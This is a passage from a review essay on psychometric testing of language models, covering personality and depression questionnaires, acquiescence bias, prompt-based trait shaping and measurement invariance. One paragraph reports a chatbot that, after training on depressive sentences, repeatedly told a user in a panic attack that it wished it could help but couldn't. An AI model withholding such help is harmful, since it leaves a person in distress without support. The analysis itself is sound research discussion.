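All six changes after depressive and high-coherence training went in the predicted direction, with p-values below the usual limit of 0.05. This is the best result in the study because the training text moved the scores as intended even though it had nothing to do with the questionnaires' format.

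The hateful text was the control. If the questionnaires only registered negative language, hateful text should have changed the scores much as depressive text did. Reuben and colleagues point out that none of the hateful text's effects were statistically significant. But the changes were still sizeable. Coherence fell by 0.65 after hateful training, compared with 0.81 after depressive training, and the depression score rose by 0.37, compared with 0.67. With only seven models, a large effect can easily fail to reach significance at the 0.05 level.

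The p-values imply 95% confidence intervals for the effects of hateful text. The interval for coherence runs from about −1.3 to just above 0, so hateful text may have lowered coherence as much as depressive text did. The interval for the depression score, about −0.2 to 0.9, also includes the effect of depressive text. However, hateful text probably changed the anxiety score by no more than 0.2, compared with 0.31 for depressive text. The control therefore gives some evidence that the anxiety score reflects more than general negativity, but hardly any that the coherence and depression scores do.

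Even the anxiety result has another explanation. Depressive sentences are likely to contain words such as "hopeless" and "worried", which resemble the questionnaire items more closely than insults do. A better control would use the vocabulary of depression without the mood, such as sentences from a medical textbook. If these changed the scores just as much, the models would have learned word associations rather than a depressive outlook.

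There are two further reasons to be careful with these numbers. The researchers ran nine tests, and if the significance threshold is lowered to about 0.006 to correct for this, only two effects remain significant: the fall in coherence after depressive text and the fall in anxiety after high-coherence text. The scores before training also differ between the three parts of the table. Coherence starts at 0.30, 0.45 or 0.81, which is odd if these are the same seven models, because the models are deterministic and should give the same answers each time.

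The added classifier could also have distorted the scores. Reuben and colleagues found that training on MNLI by itself lowered anxiety and depression scores. In the experiment, they trained the classifier only once, before training on the new text, so it cannot explain the change in scores. They also report that the new training hardly affected performance on MNLI, so the scores probably did not change simply because the classifier had stopped working. The comparison of the 88 models is more vulnerable to this distortion. If some models react more strongly to MNLI training than others, part of the difference in their anxiety scores comes from the measuring procedure.

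Reuben and colleagues also say that strengthening coherence reduces anxiety and depression in models, as theory predicts for people. Their experiment doesn't show that the change in coherence caused the other changes, because the hopeful sentences could have lowered all three kinds of negative association directly.

The study partly supports the first of the five premises, because a model's answers tend to stay similar when words are replaced with synonyms. The reliabilities, the expected correlations and the response to training give some support to the second, although the study doesn't separate the three constructs from one another or from negative vocabulary. For the fifth, the study shows that training can move a score in a chosen direction, but it doesn't show that behaviour outside the test also changes.

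The only evidence on behaviour is an anecdote that Reuben and colleagues included in the preprint but left out of the published version. They trained a small chatbot on the depressive sentences and told it that the user might be having a panic attack. Before training, the chatbot offered to try to help. Afterwards, it consistently replied that it wished it could help but couldn't. One chatbot's response to one situation can't support premise 3, and the study doesn't test premise 4. The models in the published study are also an older kind than today's chatbots, and a method designed for them may not carry over to systems that answer in whole paragraphs.

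### Giving 18 models two personality tests

Serapio-García and colleagues first asked whether a personality score from a language model means anything. Their 18 models, 12 instruction-tuned and six base, came from Google's PaLM family, Meta's Llama 2, the French company Mistral and OpenAI. They later published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (2025). The detailed figures below come from the 2025 version of the preprint.

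The main test was the IPIP-NEO, a questionnaire with 300 items, 60 for each of the Big Five traits. The researchers added a second Big Five questionnaire, the 44-item Big Five Inventory, and 11 scales for related attributes such as aggression and creativity. They presented each item in a fresh context and took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer.

To create a group of respondents from a single model, the researchers varied the text around the items. They used 50 short biographies, five ways of introducing an item and five ways of listing the answers, for a total of 1,250 combinations. One biography mentions a love of mushroom ravioli, a mother who works at a bank and a job in an animal shelter. The model answered all the questionnaires with each combination, which counted as one simulated respondent, so the researchers could correlate scores on different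 tests across respondents. The questionnaires had 419 items in total, so each model gave 523,750 answers.

A model had to pass several checks. For reliability, Cronbach's alpha and two similar coefficients had to reach 0.70 on every trait. For convergent validity, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires had to correlate at 0.60 or more on average. For discriminant validity, these correlations had to exceed those between different traits by at least 0.40 on average. For criterion validity, the scores had to relate to the other scales about as strongly as they do in people.

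The third requirement matters because a model could fill in both questionnaires by giving every likeable character high marks on all desirable traits. Its scores for the same trait would then correlate highly across the questionnaires, but so would its scores for different traits such as extraversion and conscientiousness, and the five scores would contain little more information than one.

### Which models passed

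The results for the instruction-tuned models were:

| Model | Lowest alpha on any trait | Average same-trait correlation | Average lead over different-trait correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Flan-PaLMChilla 62B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
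| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

The number before the B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters. Mixtral is an exception because it combines several smaller networks and uses about 13 billion parameters at a time.

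By these figures, seven models passed the checks for reliability and for convergent and discriminant validity: Flan-PaLM 62B and 540B, Flan-PaLMChilla 62B, Llama 2-Chat 70B, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. However, the preprint's summary gives leads of 0.39 for Llama 2-Chat 70B and 0.38 for GPT-4o mini, so both would narrowly fail. The other five pass either way, though Mixtral is exactly at the threshold.

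All six base models failed, and their scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.05. The base version of PaLM 62B had an alpha of −0.55 for conscientiousness. Alpha becomes negative when recoded items tend to correlate negatively with one another, as they do when a respondent agrees with both a statement and its opposite. Size didn't help, since the 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 was as unreliable as the smallest.

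A test can give reliable scores without separating traits well. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were highly consistent and its two extraversion scores agreed well, but the correlations between different traits averaged 0.55. Even for GPT-4o, the average was 0.42. The test can distinguish the five traits in these models, but the traits overlap a good deal.

Criterion validity was better in the larger instruction-tuned models. In Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement and at 0.73 with valuing conformity, and people show similar links. But the values were also measured with questionnaires, which the same model answered under the same biographies. A model trained on many descriptions of conscientious people can predict how such a person would answer. Serapio-García and colleagues similarly propose that the abilities behind good reading comprehension help models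 imitate personality.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* calls the result the first scientifically validated personality test framework for popular chatbots. The study's published abstract more cautiously describes the measurements as reliable and valid in some models "under specific prompting configurations". The caution is justified because the researchers created the differences between respondents by changing the biography and wording, so high reliability in this group is not evidence that the model has a steady character of its own.

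The 1,250 respondents are also less varied than they might seem, because each biography occurs 25 times. Serapio-García and colleagues considered the variation unsuitable for a proper factor analysis and ran one only as an exploration. In Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, more than 72% of the items belonged to the factor expected from human data. In Mixtral, which had passed the other checks, fewer than 45% did.

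### Turning traits up and down with adjectives

In the second part of the study, the researchers tried to set each trait to a chosen level. They started with a list of paired adjectives that psychologists had linked to the Big Five, such as "silent" and "talkative" for extraversion, and expanded it to 104 adjectives. They then used words such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" to divide each pair into nine levels. At level 4 for extraversion, slightly below the middle, the model had to answer as someone "a bit silent" and "a bit timid". At level 9, it had to answer as someone "extremely talkative" and "extremely bold".

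Combining five traits, nine levels and 50 biographies produced 2,250 prompts. Twelve instruction-tuned models took the 300-item questionnaire under every prompt. The average correlation between the requested level and the score was at least 0.80 for every model except Llama 2-Chat 7B.

Correlations show whether the scores rise in the right order but not how far they move. Flan-PaLM 540B's median extraversion score rose from 1.07 at the lowest level to 4.98 at the highest, on a scale from 1 to 5. Across the five traits, its scores moved by an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4. Mistral 7B Instruct's scores also rose in roughly the right order, but its median extraversion score moved only from 2.32 to 3.10.

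Scores moved less when the prompt set all five traits at once to "extremely high" or "extremely low". The average movement fell to about 2.5 points for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o and to 0.62 for Flan-PaLM 8B. When the researchers requested one trait at a time, scores for the other traits stayed fairly stable, although conscientiousness and neuroticism drifted somewhat.

The models succeeded partly because they can follow instructions. A prompt that describes someone as extremely talkative almost dictates the answer to an item about talking a lot. Serapio-García and colleagues reduced this overlap by using the IPIP-NEO, whose items mostly describe habits and preferences and don't repeat the prompt's adjectives. But a model still needs only a good understanding of English to fill in the questionnaire for the person described. So the experiment is good evidence that the models know what the trait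 words mean, but weaker evidence that they have traits.

### From questionnaire scores to social-media posts

Comparing questionnaires with questionnaires has its limits, so the researchers also looked at another kind of output. They gave the largest model from each family (Flan-PaLM 540B, Llama 2-Chat 70B, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and GPT-4o) the same 2,250 descriptions as before and asked it to write Facebook status updates as the person described, on topics such as work, family and romantic life. They aimed to collect 1.125 million updates from each model except Flan-PaLM.

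A program called Apply Magic Sauce then estimated the writer's personality from the text. Its developers had trained it on people's status updates from a research collection that was never public, so the language models are unlikely to have seen them. Using a separate program is clearly better than asking a model to judge its own posts.

The questionnaire scores and the personality estimates from the posts had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.38 in people. The requested level also correlated strongly with the estimates, from 0.47 for openness in Flan-PaLM 540B to 0.89 for agreeableness in GPT-4o. Flan-PaLM 540B often used words such as "hate", "depressed" and "nervous" when the researchers asked for extreme neuroticism, and words such as "happy" and "relaxing" when they asked for very low neuroticism.

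Serapio-García and colleagues conclude that the test robustly predicts personality in the models' behaviour. But the same description produced both the test answers and the posts. If a prompt says that someone is extremely anxious, the model will choose anxious answers and write anxious posts, and the two will agree even if neither reflects anything else about the model.

The shared description could easily account for the whole correlation between test scores and posts. If the requested level were the only link between them, their correlation should be roughly the product of their separate correlations with that level. For extraversion in GPT-4o, that product is 0.98 × 0.83, or 0.81. Averaged over all five traits and four models, it is about 0.73, which is higher than the observed 0.67. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the observed one also includes prompts that targeted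 other traits.

The comparison with people is also uneven, because the researchers pushed the models from one extreme of each trait to the other, and correlations are higher when respondents differ more. Few people are extremely silent, extremely timid and extremely unadventurous all at once. To find out whether the test adds anything, researchers could keep the requested level fixed and check whether biographies with higher questionnaire scores still lead to more extraverted posts. They could also give the test without any personality description and compare models in ordinary conversations.

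An effect of the prompt can look like an effect of the trait. Serapio-García and colleagues noticed that posts by people with very low openness expressed conservative political views, and they suggest that the training data may link the two. But their prompt for such a person includes the words "extremely socially conservative", which is enough to explain the views without any such link.

The study supports premise 1 for a model combined with a particular description, since the larger instruction-tuned models answered coherently and their scores stayed consistent when the wording around the items changed. It doesn't establish a stable tendency in the model alone. It tests premise 2 more fully than Reuben and colleagues did by checking whether the traits can be told apart, and in at least five models they can. The construct may still be the personality of the character described rather than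 the model's, as with the actor who answers for a nervous clerk.

On premise 3, Serapio-García says in St John's College, Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* that the method can test how well an evaluation predicts "behaviour in the real world". The posts are a first step, but they are short pieces written on request and to a given character. Later studies have looked at behaviour further from the questionnaire. Premise 4 remains untested, because the description the researchers wrote is enough to explain both the scores and the posts.

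The support for premise 5 is stronger. Adjectives in the prompt changed how the models wrote, and by roughly the requested amount. The shop's engineers could use this method to make their chatbot "a bit uncooperative" and would probably notice a difference in its tone. They wouldn't need a questionnaire to write that prompt, but they could use one to check how far agreeableness had moved and whether other traits had moved too. They would still have to count the refunds and look for unwanted effects. Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) later studied such effects with the same adjectives in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*.

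Developers have since replaced all 18 models with newer ones. Reliability and validity improved with size and instruction tuning, so current chatbots may well pass the same checks, but researchers would still have to measure their scores.

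## Whether a score reflects a trait or a habit of answering

The studies by Reuben, Serapio-García and their colleagues did not show that a model has a lasting trait when nobody has assigned it a character. Premise 1 requires a stable tendency, but a habit of picking high numbers is also a stable tendency. Such a habit can make a questionnaire look reliable even though the scores give the engineers no information about neuroticism or agreeableness.

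### Error, bias and trait

A high rating for "I worry about things" may come from random error, response bias or neuroticism, the trait being measured. Random error changes when the researcher repeats the test, but response bias and neuroticism persist. Response bias pushes all ratings the same way, whereas neuroticism raises the rating for "I worry about things" and lowers the rating for "I keep my cool".

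The best-known response bias is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an older estimate of around 10% for its size in human surveys. Habits of answering can also distort tasks without statements. A respondent who picks lottery B out of habit looks fond of risk if B is always the risky option. To distinguish the habit from a taste for risk, the researcher has to make A the risky option in some problems, which serves the same purpose as a reverse-keyed item.

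### Separating the trait from the bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, describe the answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$ as

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5), $\theta_i$ is the trait level on the same scale, $b_i$ is the response bias and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random error. The keying $k_j$, which multiplies the trait but not the bias, is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one.

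Over many items the random error averages out. A respondent's mean raw rating, before any recoding, is then

$$\bar{R}_f = \theta + b \qquad \text{and} \qquad \bar{R}_r = 2m - \theta + b$$

for the forward and reverse items. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

$$\hat\theta = m + \frac{\bar{R}_f - \bar{R}_r}{2} \qquad\qquad \hat b = \frac{\bar{R}_f + \bar{R}_r}{2} - m$$

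Suppose a person and a language model both fill in a neuroticism questionnaire. Both average 4.2 on the forward items, but the person averages 1.8 on the reverse items and the model averages 4.0.

| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Forward items, raw mean | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Reverse items, raw mean | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| Reverse items after recoding | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Estimated trait | 3 + (4.2 − 1.8)/2 = 4.2 | 3 + (4.2 − 4.0)/2 = 3.1 |
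| Estimated bias | (4.2 + 1.8)/2 − 3 = 0 | (4.2 + 4.0)/2 − 3 = 1.1 |

The person is neurotic and the model tends to choose high numbers, but a questionnaire with only forward items would give both a score of 4.2. Adding more forward items wouldn't help, because each one measures the same sum of trait and bias, which is 4.2 + 0 for the person and 3.1 + 1.1 for the model. A questionnaire with only reverse items would give the model a score of 2.0, making it look unusually calm.

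*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models that stand in for survey respondents, miscalculated acquiescence by subtracting the reverse mean from the forward mean. By that index, the person above scores 2.4 and the model only 0.2, so the person, who answered consistently, appears more acquiescent than the model. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), which corrects the audit, uses the average of the two means instead and reverses model answers that the audit had left unreversed. With both corrections, the estimated acquiescence of GPT-5.4 mini fell from 1.29 to 0.21 standard deviations.

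### What the correlation between the two means reveals

Meyer and colleagues' main test compares many respondents. If these differ only in neuroticism, those with higher forward means have lower reverse means, and the two correlate negatively. If they differ only in their liking for high numbers, both means rise together and correlate positively. When both differ, the constant $2m$ drops out and the covariance is

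$$\text{Cov}(\theta + b,\; -\theta + b) = -\sigma_\theta^2 + \text{Cov}(\theta, b) - \text{Cov}(b, \theta) + \sigma_b^2 = \sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$$

The covariance is negative when respondents differ more in the trait and positive when they differ more in the bias. The two middle terms cancel, so the sign is informative even if trait and bias are related. If they are independent, each mean has a variance of $\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2$ and the correlation is

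$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\theta^2}$$

Rearranging this gives $(1 + \rho)/2$ as the share of the systematic variance that comes from bias. A correlation of −1 means no bias, 0 means equal parts bias and trait differences, and +1 means no trait differences.

Meyer and colleagues gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 56 instruction-tuned models, 46 open-weight and ten commercial. Between 40% and 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. Each model counted as one respondent and answered as itself, with greedy decoding and an empty context for every item. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 20,993 people.

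| Trait | Correlation of forward and reverse means, people | Correlation, models |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 |

Bias accounts for 9 to 16% of the systematic variance between people and 81 to 90% between models. The correlations are uncertain because there are so few models, but even the lowest bound of the confidence intervals is +0.42, far from the human values.

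Five models gave the same number for all 300 items, which means they rated an item about worrying the same as one about keeping calm. Most of the five are very small, but one has 30 billion parameters. They could have created the positive correlations on their own, so the researchers also repeated the analysis without them. The correlations fell to between 0.55 and 0.74, which still puts the bias share at about 78 to 87%. *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) had already reported models that chose the same option for most items.

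### High reliability without a trait

Under the same response model, a test can have a high Cronbach's alpha even when respondents don't differ in any trait. After recoding, the covariance between two items is $\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2$ if they have the same keying and $\sigma_\theta^2 - \sigma_b^2$ if they have opposite keying. Bias therefore raises the covariance between items with the same keying and lowers it between items with opposite keying, even when $\sigma_\theta^2$ is zero.

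Take ten items and a group of models that all have exactly the same trait level. Bias supplies 0.6 of each item's variance and random error supplies 0.4. Alpha then depends only on how many items are reverse-keyed:

| Reverse-keyed items out of ten | Alpha |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.29 |
| 5 | −1.67 |

A test with no reverse-keyed items looks good enough for diagnosing individuals even when the answers reflect only a preference for certain numbers. If five items are reverse-keyed, that preference raises some item scores and lowers others, so its effects cancel in the total score and only random error remains.

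Real instruments follow this pattern closely. Meyer and colleagues added 24 measures of risk-taking to the five Big Five scales, for 29 instruments in total, and compared the models with 1,507 people. Some of the added measures were questionnaires and others were tasks, such as choosing between lotteries. On instruments with no or almost no reverse keying, the models' answers to different items correlated at 0.61 on average, and alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was close to zero, and alpha fell as low as −0.52 on one task.

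Across the 29 instruments, the higher the proportion of reverse-keyed items, the lower the average correlation between items in AI models' answers (r = −0.95). The keying alone was enough to predict almost exactly how reliable a test would appear. In people the relationship was weaker (r = −0.41), and their answers were still consistent on balanced instruments. The human figure may be negative because reverse-keyed items are often slightly worse.

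A researcher can therefore produce a profile by choosing which items to use. An engineer who scored the shop's chatbots on forward-keyed agreeableness items could get a different ranking from a colleague who used the reverse-keyed ones, even if both followed the manual. Premise 1 requires the score to hold when the questions are reworded, and asking about calmness instead of worry is a fair rewording.

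To check for simpler explanations, the researchers repeated the analysis under ten conditions, varying whether the model saw its earlier answers, whether they read its text or its token probabilities, and the order of the options. The link between keying and consistency stayed between −0.83 and −0.95. Many reverse-keyed items contain "not", which language models handle unreliably, but leaving the items with "not" out of the Big Five analysis changed the correlations by at most 0.08.

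The source of the bias is unclear. Some models leaned towards the low end of the scale and others towards the high end, although developers train chatbots to please users, which might lead them to agree with everything. Meyer and colleagues also found that each model's bias was fairly stable in direction and size, especially within one type of instrument. Their abstract calls the profiles artifacts of the instrument and "not properties of the models themselves". That goes too far, since a stable tendency to choose high numbers is a property of a model, though not the one named on the questionnaire.

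### Larger and commercial models

Half of the models in the panel have 7.5 billion parameters or fewer, which is small for a modern chatbot, so the 81 to 90% may not apply to the systems most people use. Among the 46 open models, the bias declined only weakly with size, with correlations from −0.14 to −0.25, none of them statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval for the −0.25 correlation runs from about −0.50 to 0.04, so size could still matter moderately.

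The commercial models, which included versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok, were less biased than the open models. Averaged over the instruments that had both kinds of items, their bias index was 0.23, compared with 0.48 for the open models. The index for people's averaged answers was 0.09, but this is a hard standard to match because averaging thousands of people cancels out their individual habits. The typical individual had about as much bias as the commercial models on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about half as much on openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few for firm conclusions.

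Another limitation of the variance shares is that they describe only how models differ from one another, so they don't reflect a trait that all models share equally. If every developer trained its chatbot to be equally agreeable, bias would explain 100% of the variance. This scenario doesn't fit Meyer and colleagues' panel very well, because most models' estimated traits were near the midpoint of the scale, but it may fit larger models. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, found that agreeableness rose and neuroticism fell with model size, beyond the range typical of people. A bias toward high numbers could hardly produce that pattern on a questionnaire with mixed keying. The larger models must be responding to the content of the items, though they may just be choosing the socially desirable answer.

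### Rewording, reordering and repeating

Researchers doubted that the scores were stable before anyone separated bias from trait. In *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) gave the IPIP-NEO to ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models, using three prompts from earlier studies. One prompt labelled the options with letters, one labelled them with numbers, and one only asked for a number from 1 to 5. The researchers then reversed the order of the options or the direction of the scale.

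ChatGPT's extraversion score was 4.57 with the first prompt, 3.22 with the second and 2.47 with the third. Across both experiments, 29 of 30 comparisons were statistically significant for ChatGPT, as were between 19 and 26 of 30 for the Llama 2 models. Gupta and colleagues argue that nobody can say which prompt gives the right score, because a self-report has no correct answer.

ChatGPT's neuroticism score fell from 4.27 with one prompt to 3.20 and 2.52 with two others, and its scores for extraversion and the other three traits fell too. That looks more like a change in how the model used the rating scale than a change in all five traits. With one prompt, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a mean of 4.0 on the 60 neuroticism items and a standard deviation of zero. If the researchers had recoded the reverse-keyed items, a model that always answered 4 would have had a mixture of 4s and 2s.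 The published scores therefore seem to be raw ratings, in which reverse-keyed items do nothing to offset response bias. Recoding would probably have made the prompts look less different, but it would also have shown that the content of the items hardly affected some models' answers.

Newer results show a smaller effect from the order of options. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian attitudes in language models, found that reversing the options changed scores by an average of 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. This rules out a strong pull towards one position that all the models share, though larger shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

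Tosato and colleagues ran the largest study of rewording and reordering questions, using models from 1 billion to more than 600 billion parameters. They used the 44-item Big Five Inventory and a 27-item test of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others). Each model answered the questions in 250 random orders, with its earlier answers visible, and the researchers also wrote 100 paraphrases of each question. Most runs used a temperature of zero, so random token selection could not explain the differences in answers.

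Answers became more consistent as models grew, but even above 400 billion parameters their standard deviation was more than 0.3 on the five-point scale, which the researchers consider a serious instability. A model that answers a question with 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3 on that question. A Big Five score averages about nine such answers, so if they varied independently, the score would have a standard deviation of only 0.1. They may not be independent, though, because later questions in a run share the same earlier conversation.

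Some of the expected remedies failed:

- Letting models reason in writing before they answered made the answers more variable, as different runs produced different justifications.
- Replacing items about human experience with items suited to a chatbot made no significant difference. "Is depressed, blue", for example, became "Focuses on negative aspects".
- Showing models their earlier answers made the four largest more consistent and the 19 smaller ones much less so.

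Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour. Variation in questionnaire ratings is weak evidence for such a general claim, and they acknowledge that self-reports may not reflect how a model behaves.

Results are more consistent when the same test is simply repeated, at least in recent studies. *Personality testing of Large Language Models* (2023) tested models on two occasions and found that GPT-4 and Gemini gave inconsistent results on most instruments, while Llama 3 and GPT-4o were stable on almost all. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's Big Five scores stayed stable for about four months, across two versions of the model. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used items written for language models and found correlations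 of at least 0.965 between separate runs.

Such numbers are higher than people usually achieve, but they don't mean the same thing. A person who gives the same answers after a month has had time to forget the first ones and has been through different moods. A model that starts with an empty context has had no such interval, so repeating the test mostly measures how much randomness the researcher allowed. Repeating the test also can't distinguish a trait from a bias, because either would produce the same answers again.

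The same caution applies to two recent studies that report stable profiles, because a model with a fixed preference for the number 4 would have a stable and distinct profile in both. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave nine models seven instruments, five times each in Chinese and in English, and found a distinct profile for each model. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) found personality scores more stable than scores for psychiatric symptoms. It adds that stable responses don't necessarily indicate stable internal states.

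Premise 1 therefore holds in a limited form. Many recent models give nearly the same answers when researchers repeat a questionnaire, and the largest of them change their answers only moderately when researchers reorder or paraphrase it. But models often fail to give opposite answers to questions that should have them, and when they fail, a stable score is no evidence of a stable trait.

### Could a better test find a trait?

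One remedy is to reverse-key half of a questionnaire's items, which cancels the bias. The remaining trait differences between models are small, but a long test could detect them. For neuroticism, the trait accounts for 16% of the systematic variance among the models Meyer and colleagues studied. If systematic differences make up 60% of each item's variance, roughly as on the forward-keyed instruments, their response model implies a reliability (alpha) of about 0.85 for 60 balanced items.

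This would only work if a model's bias is equally strong on all items. If a model leans towards high numbers more on forward items than on reverse ones, half of the difference ends up in the trait estimate. A high alpha on a balanced test would therefore be encouraging but not conclusive, and researchers would still have to check that the forward and reverse halves rank the models alike. Meyer and colleagues propose keeping the items and reversing the answer scale for half of them, which would take less work but which nobody has tested yet.

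Another objection is that the study treats each model as a single respondent. When Serapio-García and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same 300 items with varying biographies, alpha was at least 0.95 on every trait. Acquiescence can't explain this, because it lowers alpha on a balanced questionnaire. The two studies are compatible, since the first compared models without an assigned character, while Serapio-García and colleagues compared characters that a model can play. Large models can evidently answer forward and reverse items consistently when the prompt describes someone to answer for.

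Meyer and colleagues reply that a deployed model's default behaviour matters most. That is true for someone who opens a chatbot and starts typing, but not for the shop, which writes its own instructions. Even under fixed instructions, a model's score can stay steady while its behaviour changes during a conversation. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models' descriptions of their assigned characters changed by 0.2 points or less on average between the sixth and eighteenth turns, but observers' ratings of the strongest characters fell by 2.7 to 4 points over the conversation.

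A model may have traits even if a human questionnaire fails to measure them, because items such as "I like to go to parties" may be poor questions for a chatbot. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) found that one dimension accounted for 47.1% of the differences between 50 models on 45 questionnaires. If models differed only in their tendency to choose high numbers, an item's content would not affect how it related to that dimension. But human ratings of the items' content explained 22.1% of the variation in those relations. The models therefore differ in how they respond to content, though a single dimension can't represent all the traits that the 45 questionnaires are meant to measure.

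The best evidence for stable differences between models comes from a study without questionnaires. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting, concrete or moral a word is. Each model rated each word five times per scale, which produced 74.9 million ratings. The researchers split every rating into parts:

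$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \tau_i + \beta_j + \iota_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijk}$$

The overall average is $\mu$. The term $\tau_i$ is the part of word $i$'rating that all models share, $\beta_j$ is model $j$'s general tendency to give high or low ratings, and $\varepsilon_{ijk}$ is the noise in repetition $k$. The term $\iota_{ij}$ is the part of the rating specific to model $j$ and word $i$. If one model keeps rating "thunder" as more exciting than the other models do, even after the researchers subtract its general tendency, the difference belongs to $\iota_{ij}$.

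These individual views made up 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for whether it seems masculine or feminine. In simulated data without any individual views, the figure stayed below 0.033%. A model's individual views on 13 of the scales also predicted its individual views on the remaining one better than other models' views did.

So at least some models have stable dispositions that are neither noise nor a preference for certain numbers. These dispositions are much narrower than agreeableness, and it is unknown whether a model that rates thunder as unusually exciting behaves any differently as a result. Kriegmair and Wulff also don't know whether the dispositions persist when the words appear in context, as they would in any real conversation.

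## Whether a test measures the same thing in people and in models

A model may have stable dispositions that are not the traits psychologists have found in people. There is a lot of evidence about what scores on an agreeableness questionnaire mean, but all of it comes from human respondents. Engineers can rely on it for a chatbot only if the items work the same way in chatbots as in people. Researchers who defend premise 2, that the test measures an identified construct in the model, often take this equivalence for granted.

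### Measurement invariance

Psychometricians call this condition measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use a definition that William Meredith published in 1993:

$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

Here $X$ stands for the answers, $\xi$ for the construct, $y$ for a level of the construct, $g$ for the group and $F$ for the probability distribution of the answers. If researchers know how extraverted a respondent is, learning that the respondent is a language model should not change the answers they expect. The groups may still differ in how extraverted they are on average.

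Researchers often test weaker versions of the condition, using the factor model $X_j = \nu_j + \lambda_j \xi + \varepsilon_j$. Configural invariance means the same items belong to the same factors in both groups. Metric invariance means the loadings $\lambda_j$ are also equal. Scalar invariance further requires equal intercepts $\nu_j$. Without equal intercepts, a difference between the groups' average scores may come from the items.

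Take the extraversion item "I like to go to parties". Suppose researchers had some independent way of telling how extraverted a chatbot is, for example from how talkative and enthusiastic it is in conversation. The average answers on a scale from 1 to 5 might look like this:

| Respondents | Low extraversion | Average | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Chatbots, lower intercept | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
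| Chatbots, zero loading | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

In the second row, chatbots tend to disagree with the item because they don't go to parties, but the livelier ones disagree less. The item still ranks the chatbots correctly, but it makes a very lively chatbot look less extraverted than the average person. In the third row, every chatbot picks the midpoint because it has no body and no social life, so the item provides no information about extraversion. The answer could also depend on something else, such as whether the developer trained the model to deny having human experiences.

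Models have trouble with questionnaire items about extraversion. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, nine models gave no usable answer to 25% of these items on one questionnaire and 36% on another, even after five attempts. The figure was below 3.4% for items about dominance or cruelty.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues examine the item "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which belongs to openness. In a sample of 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on openness, so openness explained about 36% of the variance in the answers. They then gave GPT-4 the whole questionnaire 100 times at a temperature of 1. The item's loading on openness was 0.25, or about 6% of the variance, and it was almost as strongly related to neuroticism (0.24) and conscientiousness (−0.21).

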